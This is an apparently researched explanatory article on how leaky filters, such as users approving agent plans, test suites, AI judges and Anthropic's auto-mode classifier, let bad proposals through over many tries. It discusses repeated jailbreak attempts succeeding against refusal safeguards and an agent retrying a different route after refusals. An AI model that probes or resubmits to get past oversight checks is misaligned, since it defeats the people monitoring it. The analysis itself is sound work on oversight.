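# Adverse Selection in What Passes an Imperfect Filter After Many Proposals

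## What is a leaky filter, and what does adverse selection mean here?

A filter is any check that accepts or rejects proposals one at a time, such as an editor reading submissions, a suite of automatic tests on a computer program, or an AI model grading another model's answers. Nearly all filters are leaky, meaning that they have some small probability of accepting a proposal they should reject. A one-in-a-hundred chance of error may be tolerable for a single bad proposal, but a thousand bad proposals would lead to about ten errors. The bad proposals that get through also often include a disproportionate share of the kinds the filter is worst at recognising. Economists call a similar problem in markets adverse selection, and the term applies to filters with some adjustment.

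Plan mode in Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a small example of this arrangement. The assistant reads the user's files and writes a plan, and in an ordinary session it edits nothing until the user approves. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can also answer "No, keep planning" and say what to change, and the assistant then drafts another plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes much the same routine for a rival agent. Suppose a user asks for a tidier database. The user rejects the first plan because it would delete the backups, and the second because it would take the website offline. The third looks fine, so the user accepts it. It may be good, or it may have an equally serious fault in a place where this user does not look.

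Rejections like these are common. Users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the prompts asking permission to run a single command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### The basic quantities

Each plan is a proposal, a candidate submitted to the filter. The assistant is the generator, meaning whatever produces the proposals, whether a person, a model or a random process. The user with the veto is the filter, which papers on language models usually call a verifier. A proposal is good or bad according to what it would do, regardless of whether the filter passes it.

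Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer goes through 1,000 plans:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Bad plans | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of good proposals among those submitted, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The miss rate, written *p*, is the probability that the filter accepts a bad proposal, here 40 in 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of accepted proposals that are good, here 180 in 220, or about 82%.

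It is easy to read a 5% miss rate as a promise that 5% of what gets accepted is bad. In the table 18% of it is bad, because the miss rate counts along the row of bad plans and precision counts down the column of accepted ones. The gap widens as the generator gets worse. Give the same reviewer 1,000 plans of which only 20 are good. The reviewer still accepts 90% of the good ones, which makes 18, and 5% of the bad ones, which makes 49. Precision drops to 27% although the reviewer has not become any less careful. In symbols, with *b* for the base rate and *t* for the share of good proposals that the filter accepts,

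precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*p*).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses the same ratio to work out how often an accepted answer from a language model is correct. That paper uses different letters, with *p* for the generator's success rate and *f* for the miss rate.

"False positive" and "false negative" swap meanings between fields. McCamant notes in *About*, a set of lecture slides on computer security, that the terms can flip depending on whether one is detecting the good or the bad. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study programs that a language model writes repeatedly until one passes its tests. A pass is the positive result, so a false positive is a wrong program accepted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the assistant's commands in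 the user's place. The classifier looks for danger, so a false negative is a dangerous action let through (17% of 52 real cases), and a false positive is a harmless action blocked (0.4% on a sample of 10,000). The two false positive rates are therefore not comparable, since only the first measures leaks.

Other terms avoid the problem. In factory quality control, according to notes from the University of Rhode Island, accepting a bad lot is called the consumer's risk and rejecting a good one is called the producer's risk. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), which is also about language models, uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection". From here on, "miss rate" and "false acceptance" refer only to bad proposals getting in.

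Miss rates can be very high. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which the researchers had swapped one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of 86%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, a miss rate of 11%. Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, and the testers had no project of their own at stake, which may well have made them laxer than a developer guarding real work. Still, the testers' catch rate fell within the sessions, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts.

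So *p* varies, at least when the filter is a person, and it can also depend on the base rate. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. A reviewer who sees almost nothing but good proposals may therefore be especially likely to miss a bad one. Holding *p* fixed is a reasonable starting approximation for a test suite and a rougher one for a tired person.

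Each proposal has its own pass probability, the chance that the filter accepts it. The miss rate is the average pass probability of the bad proposals, and adverse selection depends on how much their pass probabilities vary around that average. A plan with "delete all backups" in its first line may have a pass probability near zero with almost any reviewer, while a plan that deletes them through an obscure setting may have one near 100%.

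### Where the term comes from

Insurers recognized adverse selection before they had a term for it. In 1852 the Kentucky Mutual Insurance Company warned its agents that people in poor health, or worried about their health, were more likely than others to apply for a policy. Financial History (2011) reports the warning and dates general use of the term "adverse selection" to the late nineteenth century.

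The classic analysis of adverse selection is the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which describes a used-car market where owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon" but buyers cannot tell. All the cars therefore sell at one price. That price is attractive to owners of lemons but too low for owners of good cars, so only the lemons are offered for sale.

In Akerlof's numerical version, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, yet no car is sold. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. That is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average quality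 falls to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) considered the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

Akerlof's less stylised example was health insurance for older people. If an insurer raises the premium to cover their higher risk, the healthiest applicants drop out first. The remaining pool is sicker, so the premium has to rise again. Akerlof called this "adverse selection", a term he took from insurance textbooks. In a 1956 survey in the United States, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65.

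In both markets, the terms of the transaction determine who takes part, and they attract the worse cases. A filter is similar at least in that the pool that passes differs systematically from the pool that went in, and the acceptance criteria determine how.

A filter can select adversely even when no one has private information, which the insurance definition requires. *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2010) describes buyers who know something about their own risk that the insurer doesn't, and who act on it. But if a machine assembled plans at random, without using any information about what a reviewer looks for, the reviewer would still reject its obvious blunders and accept some of its obscure ones. Intent to deceive can make the effect worse but isn't necessary for it.

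The borrowed name tends to obscure another difference. The cars on Akerlof's market are worse than cars in general, whereas a filter that accepts good proposals more readily than bad ones leaves a better pool than it received. In the table, 20% of the submitted plans are good, compared with 82% of the accepted ones. "Adverse" describes the bad plans in that improved pool, whose faults were harder for this reviewer to see than those of the bad plans the reviewer rejected.

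Even that holds only if some bad proposals are more likely to pass than others. If every bad plan had a 5% chance of passing, the 40 accepted ones would be a fair sample of the 800, with no adverse selection among them. In economics, Cohen and Siegelman similarly argued against assuming adverse selection where nobody has looked for it. They reviewed many studies testing whether people who buy more insurance are riskier, and found that they are in some markets but not in others.

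### Slips and blind spots

The 40 bad plans in the table could have passed in two ways, both of which give a miss rate of 5%. In the first, the reviewer's attention lapses on a random 5% of occasions. These are slips, and if the reviewer checked the same 40 plans again tomorrow, about 38 of them would fail. In the second, the reviewer has a blind spot, a kind of fault they never notice. The 40 plans contain that kind of fault, and the other 760 contain faults the reviewer always notices. All 40 would pass again tomorrow, because whether a plan passes this filter depends only on the plan.

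Showing everything twice separates the two. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, did this with people hunting for a letter T among Ls, a task in which observers routinely miss 5 to 10% of perfectly visible targets. Twenty participants went through 300 displays, half of them containing a T, and saw each display twice in shuffled order. Call the miss rates on the first and second showing P1 and P2, and the share of targets missed both times P12. If all errors are slips, P12 should equal P1 × P2. If all are blind spots, it should equal the smaller of P1 and P2. For a mixture, assuming that the blind spots stay put between showings, the share of targets that lie in one is

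d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12).

Suppose the plan reviewer accepts 5% of the bad plans each time and 2% of them both times. Then d is 1.9%, so about 15 of the 800 bad plans are in a blind spot. The other 25 acceptances each time are slips, which occur at a rate of about 3% on the remaining bad plans. In the letter search, Li and colleagues could not distinguish d from zero, and the errors were almost purely slips, though finding clean white letters on plain grey is about as easy as a search task gets.

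Software tests are at the opposite end. A test suite that gives the same verdict every time has no slips, so every miss is a blind spot. Stroebl and colleagues give an example from a standard set of programming exercises, in which the task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. One generated program wrongly converted decimal numbers to integers. The basic tests contained only integers, so the program passed, and it would pass on every rerun.

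AI judges fall in between. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one model compared pairs of answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with identical inputs and its randomness setting at zero. Two runs on the same item disagreed 6.4% of the time on average, and all ten runs agreed on 80% of the items. Such consistency does not show that a judge is accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first, which would get a perfect score for repeatability and be useless. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) observes that averaging over repeats does not remove that sort of bias.

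Changing the judge may not help much, because some wrong answers convince most judges. Iyengar examined eight AI judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. A randomly chosen judge accepted a wrong answer 51% of the time. If the judges erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would be accepted by six or more of them, but a third were. Iyengar's model therefore gives each answer its own probability of being accepted, on a scale from never to always, with slips at one end and blind spots at the other.

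A filter's blind spots can be ordinary mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Gates and rankers

Everything so far concerns a gate, which accepts or rejects each proposal by a fixed standard, without regard to the others. A ranker compares proposals and keeps the best. Stroebl and colleagues make the same distinction and add that people often call rankers verifiers too, so a paper's title may not show which of the two it is about.

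A gate can reject every proposal, but a ranker always selects one, even if all of them are bad. A bad proposal's chance of passing a gate doesn't depend on how many others there are. To win a ranking, it must outscore all the others, so the winning score becomes more extreme as the number of proposals grows. Strong selection on a score can weaken the link between the score and the quality it stands for (a Goodhart effect). In Iyengar's terms, picking at random among accepted answers gives the average precision of everything accepted, whereas picking the top scorer gives the precision at the very top of the scale, which may be higher or lower.

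### Three separate questions

People who worry about a leaky filter may have any of three things in mind. One is the probability that it accepts at least one bad proposal. For the invented reviewer, this is 5% with a single bad plan and rises with every further bad plan submitted. Another is the share of accepted proposals that are bad. For the same reviewer, this was 18%, and it stays there however many plans the reviewer reads, provided the mix of plans stays the same.

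That proviso fails when the generator learns. A random generator draws its proposals independently from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier verdicts. An adaptive generator changes its proposals in response to them, as the planning assistant does when the user says what to fix. Anthropic's classifier also gives the assistant a reason for each refusal, and the assistant may try another route until it has been refused three times in a row or twenty times in total. Such feedback can raise the base rate if the generator learns what is good, or the miss rate if it learns what passes the filter.

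Which bad proposals get in also matters. A second reading would catch most of the 40 bad plans among the 220 accepted if their errors were assorted, but it would miss them again if they all deleted the backups through the same obscure setting.

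## How fast does the risk of a bad acceptance grow with the number of proposals?

A reviewer who accepts 5% of bad plans will, more often than not, have let at least one through by the fourteenth. The calculation is easiest from the other end. The reviewer rejects any single bad plan with probability 0.95. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of rejecting all 14 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 14 times, or 49%, which leaves a 51% chance of at least one bad acceptance. For *n* independent bad proposals and a miss rate *p*,

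risk of at least one bad acceptance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *np* is small, the risk is close to *np*. Five bad proposals at a miss rate of 1% give a risk of 4.9%, compared with an *np* of 5%. The approximation overestimates the risk and becomes inaccurate as *np* approaches 1. A hundred bad proposals at the same miss rate give a risk of 63%, compared with an *np* of 100%. The first bad acceptance takes 1/*p* bad proposals on average, but half the time it happens within about 0.7/*p*.

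| Miss rate | Average wait | Bad proposals for a 50% risk | Bad proposals for a 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

The right-hand column also shows a limit on what testing a filter can establish. A filter with a 1% miss rate has a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting 299 bad proposals in a row, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a filter's miss rate is much below 1%.

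To keep the total risk of accepting a bad proposal at *e* over *n* bad proposals, the filter needs a miss rate of about *e*/*n*. A 5% risk over 100 bad proposals requires a miss rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and ten times as many bad proposals require a rate ten times lower. A miss rate of *e*/*n* keeps the total risk within *e* even when the filter's mistakes are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Statisticians who run many tests at once divide their tolerated error in the same way, which they call the Bonferroni correction.

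Only bad proposals count towards *n*. If four plans in five are bad, as in the invented table earlier, the reviewer has to read 17 plans rather than 14 before the risk passes 50%. The risk also depends on whether the process stops at the first acceptance. If a user wants only one plan and stops there, a good plan may be accepted first, so the chance of ending up with a bad one is at most the bad share of what the reviewer accepts, which is 18% in that table. The risk climbs towards 100% if the generator produces only bad proposals, or if the filter keeps running after each acceptance, as a spam filter does.

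If each try has a fresh chance of success and nothing limits the number of tries, a better filter delays a bad acceptance but does not prevent it. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the average wait is 1,000 bad proposals, which is nearly three years for a person who submits one a day and about 17 minutes for a program that submits one a second.

### Resubmitted lots

Quality engineers have a version of this problem in which the resubmission is written into the contract. An inspector tests a random sample from a batch of goods, called a lot, and accepts the lot if the sample contains few enough failures. Some contracts let the producer dispute a rejection and ask for a second sample. Mughal, Zain and Aziz (2015), in *Group Acceptance Sampling Plan for Re-Submitted Lots Under Generalized Pareto Distribution*, give the resulting chance of acceptance, which they credit to Govindaraju and Ganesalingam (1997).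 If a single inspection accepts the lot with probability *L*, and the producer may resubmit it *m* − 1 times, the chance is

1 − (1 − *L*)ᵐ.

This is the formula above with different letters. A bad lot that has a 5% chance of passing one inspection has a 9.8% chance of passing with one resubmission and 14.3% with two. Independence is a fair assumption here because the lot stays the same and only the items the inspector happens to draw vary.

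Producers want the arrangement because it also gives good lots another chance to pass. A good lot with a 95% chance of passing one inspection has a 99.75% chance of passing at least one of two. To protect the customer, the engineers treat the agreed risk as an error budget for the whole sequence and make each inspection stricter to stay within it. If that risk is 10%, each of two inspections may accept a bad lot 5.1% of the time, and each of three 3.5%.

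Rao, Jilani and Rao (2020), in *Group Acceptance Sampling Plans for Resubmitted Lots*, state two assumptions behind the plans. The inspector must discard the result of the first inspection, and the producer must be honest and not deliberately exploit the resampling. Discarding the first result wastes evidence, since a rejection is a reason to think the lot is bad. Mughal and colleagues point out that a different design, the two-stage plan, pools both samples instead. The honesty assumption probably matters more. A producer who knows the lot is bad can request another sample as easily as one who believes the first was unlucky, and the customer's main protection is then the contract's limit on resubmissions.

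An AI agent that tries another approach after a refusal is doing something like resubmitting a rejected proposal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the boundary the refusals were meant to set. Whether the new approach counts as a fresh chance of a bad acceptance depends on what it has in common with the old one.

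### When the tries are not independent

Suppose a filter misses 1% of bad plans on average, and the same bad plan comes back 100 times. If each miss is a random slip, with an independent 1% chance on every try, the risk that the plan is accepted at least once is 63%. Now suppose the filter has a blind spot, so that it always misses the same 1% of bad plans and always catches the rest. The risk is then 1% after one try, and it stays at 1% after a hundred tries or a million. Both filters average one miss per hundred tries, but the second filter's misses all come from the 1% of bad plans in its blind spot.

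A fixed blind spot lowers the risk only when successive tries share a plan, a kind of fault, or a task on which mistakes are hard to see. A hundred different bad plans, drawn at random, carry a 63% risk of a bad acceptance whether the filter's errors are random or fixed, because each plan has its own 1% chance of landing in the blind spot.

The plan reviewer from the earlier double-reading example had both slips and a blind spot. If one bad plan comes back 14 times, that reviewer has a 37% risk of accepting it, compared with 51% for a reviewer with the same 5% miss rate whose misses are all slips.

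Variation in pass probability between cases can only lower the average risk of at least one bad acceptance. Let *q* be the pass probability of a particular case, and let *p* be the average of *q* over cases. The filter rejects all *n* tries with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This function is convex in *q* (its graph curves upward), so its average over cases is at least its value at the average, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, by Jensen's inequality. The average risk is therefore at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For instance, if half the cases have a pass probability of zero and half have 2%, the mean is 1%, but the risk after 100 tries is 43%, compared with 63% if every case had a pass probability of 1%. The risk is lower because misses tend to be concentrated in the cases with higher pass probabilities, and repeat misses in the same case don't add to the risk of at least one.

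A convenient model for what lies between pure slips and pure blind spots is the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters, here *a* and *c*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *c*). If pass probabilities follow it, the chance that the filter rejects all *n* tries is

*c*/(*a* + *c*) × (*c* + 1)/(*a* + *c* + 1) × … × (*c* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *c* + *n* − 1).

Each factor is the chance of one more rejection given all the earlier ones, and the factors creep towards 1 because a case that has failed many times is probably a hard one to get through. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 99 the product collapses to 99/(99 + *n*). In general, for large *n*, it shrinks in proportion to *n* raised to the power −*a*. That is a power law, and it falls far more slowly than the exponential (1 − *p*)ⁿ. All the filters in this table have a mean miss rate of 1%:

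| How pass probabilities vary between cases | Risk after 100 tries | Tries for a 50% risk | Tries for a 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (pure slips) | 63% | 69 | 299 |
| Beta, *a* = 1, *c* = 99 | 50% | 99 | 1,881 |
| Beta, *a* = 0.1, *c* = 9.9 | 22% | about 9,700 | about 100 trillion |
| 1% always pass, 99% never | 1% | never | never |

With the same average miss rate, failure can therefore be nearly certain within a few hundred tries, or the risk can barely grow after the first. The difference depends on how many cases have a pass probability at or near zero. If a case has some chance of passing, a veto merely delays acceptance, but repeated tries don't help with the others.

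### The same mathematics in repeated sampling

The best data on this come from research that counts successes instead of errors. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had language models try each problem up to 10,000 times and recorded the share solved at least once. A small model, Gemma-2B, solved competitive programming problems on 0.02% of single tries. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved about 86% of them within 10,000 tries, but it solved 7.1%. In a similar comparison by Iyengar, a model that solved 27% of mathematics problems per try would have reached 96% within ten tries under the same assumption, but its measured solve rates gave 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

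*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the chance of still having no success falls so differently for a set of problems than for one problem. On each problem, it fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the simple formula requires, but the average over the set fell as a power law. The paper proves that the power law appears when the density of success rates near zero follows a power of the success rate and, under mild conditions, only then. The exponents of these two power laws differ by exactly one, so the distribution of success rates near zero determines how slowly the average falls.

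Some of their data describe a leaky filter directly. They reanalysed an experiment in which attackers repeatedly varied the wording, images or audio of 159 harmful requests that AI systems were supposed to refuse. For most of the systems, the attackers' average success followed the power law, with some requests that rarely worked. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request got through within the permitted number of tries. It had no such group of hard requests, so the risk rose faster than any power law.

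It is hard to predict from a thousand tries how a given filter will behave after a million. A case that has never passed in a thousand tries may have a pass probability of one in ten thousand or of exactly zero, and these imply very different risks over a million tries. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a whole distribution to the counts, including the number of cases with no success. On artificial data, this recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting, but the method still extrapolates a chosen curve beyond the observed data. They also suspect that benchmark designers partly produce the power-law pattern by choosing problems with a spread of difficulty, which is a reason not to assume any particular exponent for a filter in ordinary use. When only the average miss rate *p* is known, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ is still a useful upper bound on the average risk from *n*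 tries at one case.

### Does a person's miss rate stay constant?

If a reviewer's miss rate changes from one proposal to the next but the misses stay independent, the chance of rejecting every bad proposal is still the product of the separate chances of rejection. A reviewer who misses 1% of the first fifty bad proposals and 2% of the next fifty has a 78% chance of accepting at least one, compared with 63% at a steady 1%. This calculation is easy, but it is difficult to know how a person's miss rate will change.

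The risk depends partly on how rare bad proposals are, as in the baggage-screening task mentioned earlier. Wolfe and colleagues ran that experiment in 2005, and psychologists have since repeated it in many forms. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, and drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target. When targets were rare, the criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards "nothing there", a very large shift, but sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller,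 since small studies reported the biggest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

The rise in the miss rate partly cancels the benefit of a better generator. If half of 1,000 proposals are bad and a reviewer misses 10% of the bad ones, 50 bad proposals get in. If the generator improves until only 1% are bad, and the miss rate rises fourfold, as in the baggage task, to 40%, then 4 get in. Bad submissions fall by a factor of 50, but bad acceptances fall by a factor of only about 12.

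It is less clear whether this carries over to someone judging plans. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, and few reviewers get such prompt feedback. Researchers have found the opposite effect when people sort items into categories without feedback. As one category becomes rare, people stretch it to cover more, so a reviewer who seldom sees a bad plan might start objecting to harmless ones. Judging a plan is at least as much like sorting as like searching a suitcase for a knife, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

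Where the effect does occur, it is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of trials with many targets and with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms.

### Approval rates are not miss rates

Anthropic reported that users of its coding assistant accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the 3% rejection rate given earlier corresponds to 97% approval. We can infer very little about the miss rate from these figures. Suppose that 10 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous and the user approves 970. The 30 refusals may include all ten dangerous prompts or none of them, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness either, since a careful user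 with a well-behaved agent would approve nearly everything.

To measure the miss rate, someone has to plant proposals known to be bad. In Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, described earlier, the miss rate was 86%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a lower figure with different people and milder faults. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 such requests, or 40%. Approval rates ranged from 21% for announcing publicly that the user was travelling to 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so a single *p* would describe these seven actions badly. Some participants may have welcomed the phone call, so not every approval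 was clearly a mistake.

Fatigue, the usual explanation for lax approval, fits the fall in catches during Anthropic's sessions better than it fits Yan's results. Another group set their own rules in advance and so faced about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the overreaching requests that reached them. That figure overrepresents the more permissive participants, because people who had forbidden a category never saw its prompts. But even counting the blocked actions, 60% of the overreach went ahead, more than in the group with the most prompts. Of the 35 people in the rule-setting group, 33 approved at least one overreaching action, though they had fewer than six chances each on average.

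A person can also filter one kind of proposal strictly and another loosely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. These are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to be representative, but they suggest that a developer's miss rate on code would be a poor guide to their miss rate on commands.

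Many users no longer look at some commands before they run. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line tool had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users can't reject commands they never see, so the human miss rate for those commands is 100% from the first try.

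## Why are the bad proposals that pass unusually good at passing?

A filter accepts proposals with a high pass probability more often than others, so they are overrepresented among the proposals it accepts. The effect can be large, and its size follows from the mathematics of rejection sampling, in which statisticians discard part of a random sample to change its mix.

In *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951), the mathematician John von Neumann described the technique for early computers that needed random numbers. One of his examples gets fair results from a biased coin. You toss the coin twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and start again if they match. If the tosses are independent, heads-then-tails is as likely as tails-then-heads however biased the coin is, so the results you keep are fair. Because matching pairs are discarded, each fair result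 takes at least four tosses on average.

The same trick can produce almost any mix. Suppose a computer supplies numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we want numbers near 0.8 to turn up four times as often as numbers near 0.2. We can accept each number with a probability equal to the number itself, accepting 0.8 80% of the time and 0.2 20% of the time. Von Neumann did this by drawing a second random number and accepting the first if the second was no larger than that probability.

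A leaky filter does the same thing to proposals, except that nobody chose its acceptance probabilities to produce a particular mix. For any type of proposal,

share among accepted = share among submitted × pass probability / average pass probability.

The numerator is the share of all submissions that are of this type and pass, and the average pass probability is the share of all submissions that pass. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), which uses rejection sampling to make language models' simulated coin flips less biased, derives the same expression. A type's enrichment factor is its pass probability divided by the average, which is how many times as common the type is after filtering as before.

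*VOW* (2026) describes a program that deliberately uses enrichment to put a hidden watermark in a language model's text. The program divides the possible next words into a green group and a red group. It accepts every green candidate but only some red ones, chosen at random. If it accepted each red candidate with a probability of one in eight, and the model proposed green and red equally often, 89% of the words in the text would be green.

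### An example with three types

Suppose a reviewer receives 10,000 plans. Most of the bad ones have obvious faults, but a few are evasive, meaning they are likely to pass whether or not anyone designed them to.

| | Submitted | Pass probability | Accepted | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6,000 | 90% | 5,400 | 1.63 |
| Plainly bad | 3,900 | 1% | 39 | 0.02 |
| Evasive | 100 | 80% | 80 | 1.45 |
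| Total | 10,000 | 55% on average | 5,519 | |

This filter works well by most standards. It accepts only 3% of bad plans, and it cuts their share from 40% of submissions to 2.2% of accepted plans. But evasive plans make up 2.5% of the bad plans submitted and 67% of the bad plans accepted. Their enrichment factor is 27 relative to bad plans alone, which have an average pass probability of about 3%.

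The bad plans that pass are unusually good at passing only if some bad plans are more likely to pass than others. In practice, pass probabilities can differ widely. At the approval rates in Yan's experiment, an assistant that attempted unrequested phone calls and unrequested public announcements equally often would get about four calls approved for every announcement.

The wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues examined by hand had faults that the tests could not detect. One program failed on an empty list, which the basic tests did not include. Another was too slow on large inputs, and the basic tests used only small ones. The models had produced these programs by repeated independent sampling, without feedback from the tests, so the selection came entirely from the tests.

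Improving a filter where it is already strong makes the imbalance more extreme. Suppose the reviewer misses 0.1% of plain faults instead of 1%. Accepted bad plans fall from 119 to 84, and 95% of the remaining plans are now evasive. Even a reviewer who never missed a plain fault would accept the 80 evasive plans.

Improving the generator has a similar effect, which helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the basic tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. Using their data, Iyengar found that wrong programs were more likely to pass if a stronger model had written them. On one set of exercises, the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

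Both can be true because one is about the bad share of accepted programs and the other is about the miss rate. Suppose a better generator replaces 3,000 of the plainly bad plans in the table with good ones but still produces 100 evasive plans. The bad share of accepted plans falls from 2.2% to 1.1%. The miss rate rises from 3% to 9%, even though the reviewer is as careful as before, because evasive plans now make up a tenth of the bad submissions. A miss rate measured with one generator may therefore be badly wrong for another.

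### Would it pass again?

Suppose we pick one of the 119 accepted bad plans at random and give it to the same reviewer again. The reviewer has forgotten the plan, so any slips are independent of those in the first review, but the blind spots are the same. There is a 67% chance that the plan is evasive. Evasive plans pass 80% of the time and other bad plans pass 1% of the time, so the plan has a 54% chance of passing again, compared with 3% for an average bad plan.

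To get the general formula, let *q* be the pass probability of a bad proposal, as before, and let E stand for the average over all submitted bad proposals. A proposal with twice the pass probability is twice as likely to be among those accepted, so the average over accepted proposals has to count each one in proportion to *q*. This gives

average pass probability of accepted bad proposals = E[*q*²] / E[*q*].

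The variance of *q* is E[*q*²] − E[*q*]², so we can also write this as

E[*q*] + variance of *q* / E[*q*].

In the example, the average miss rate is 0.030 and the variance is 0.0152. Dividing the variance by the average gives 0.51, and adding the average gives 0.54. A low average miss rate does not protect against this effect, because the formula divides the variance by that average. When the average is small, even a small variance matters a great deal.

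Statisticians call this kind of weighting size bias. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) introduces it with a puzzle about buses. If buses come at random, ten minutes apart on average, someone who reaches the stop at an arbitrary moment waits ten minutes on average, not the five they might expect. Long gaps take up more of the day, so an arbitrary moment is more likely to fall in one, and the gap it falls in lasts 20 minutes on average. The length of a gap corresponds to the pass probability of a proposal. Arratia and colleagues also prove that size bias shifts the whole distribution upwards. For any threshold, the share of bad proposals with a pass probability above it is at least as large among those accepted as among those submitted.

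To estimate E[*q*²] / E[*q*], we can put the same bad proposals through the filter twice, as Li and colleagues did with their letter displays, and measure what fraction of those accepted the first time pass again. We do not need to know what types of bad proposal exist. The plan reviewer in the earlier double-reading example accepted 5% of the bad plans each time and 2% both times, so a bad plan that passed once had a 40% chance of passing again.

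The chance that a bad case will pass again after passing once depends on how much the miss rate varies between cases, as well as on its average. The earlier table of repeated tries had four filters, each with an average miss rate of 1%. If the misses are pure slips, the chance is 1%. It is 2% for the filter with moderate variation between cases, 10% for the one with more, and 100% for the one that always passes the same 1% of bad cases.

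### Checking again with the same filter

A second reading reduces the number of accepted bad plans from 119 to 64, because the reviewer catches nearly all of the plainly bad plans but only a fifth of the evasive ones. If the second reading missed only 3% of the remaining bad plans, as the first did of all bad plans, three or four would survive and make up 0.07% of what gets through. The actual share is 1.3%, about 18 times as high. The reviewer also mistakenly rejects 540 good plans on the second reading.

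If a proposal must pass *k* times, the filter weights each type by *q* multiplied by itself *k* times, since successive biases multiply. This table gives the expected results for the same 10,000 plans:

| Required passes | Good plans left | Plainly bad plans left | Evasive plans left | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 3,900 | 100 | 40% |
| 1 | 5,400 | 39 | 80 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4,860 | 0.4 | 64 | 1.3% |
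| 3 | 4,374 | 0.004 | 51 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 2,092 | 0 | 11 | 0.5% |

After two readings, nearly all the remaining bad plans are evasive, and each further reading removes 20% of them and 10% of the good plans. Ten readings reduce the bad share to 0.5% but also discard almost two-thirds of the good plans.

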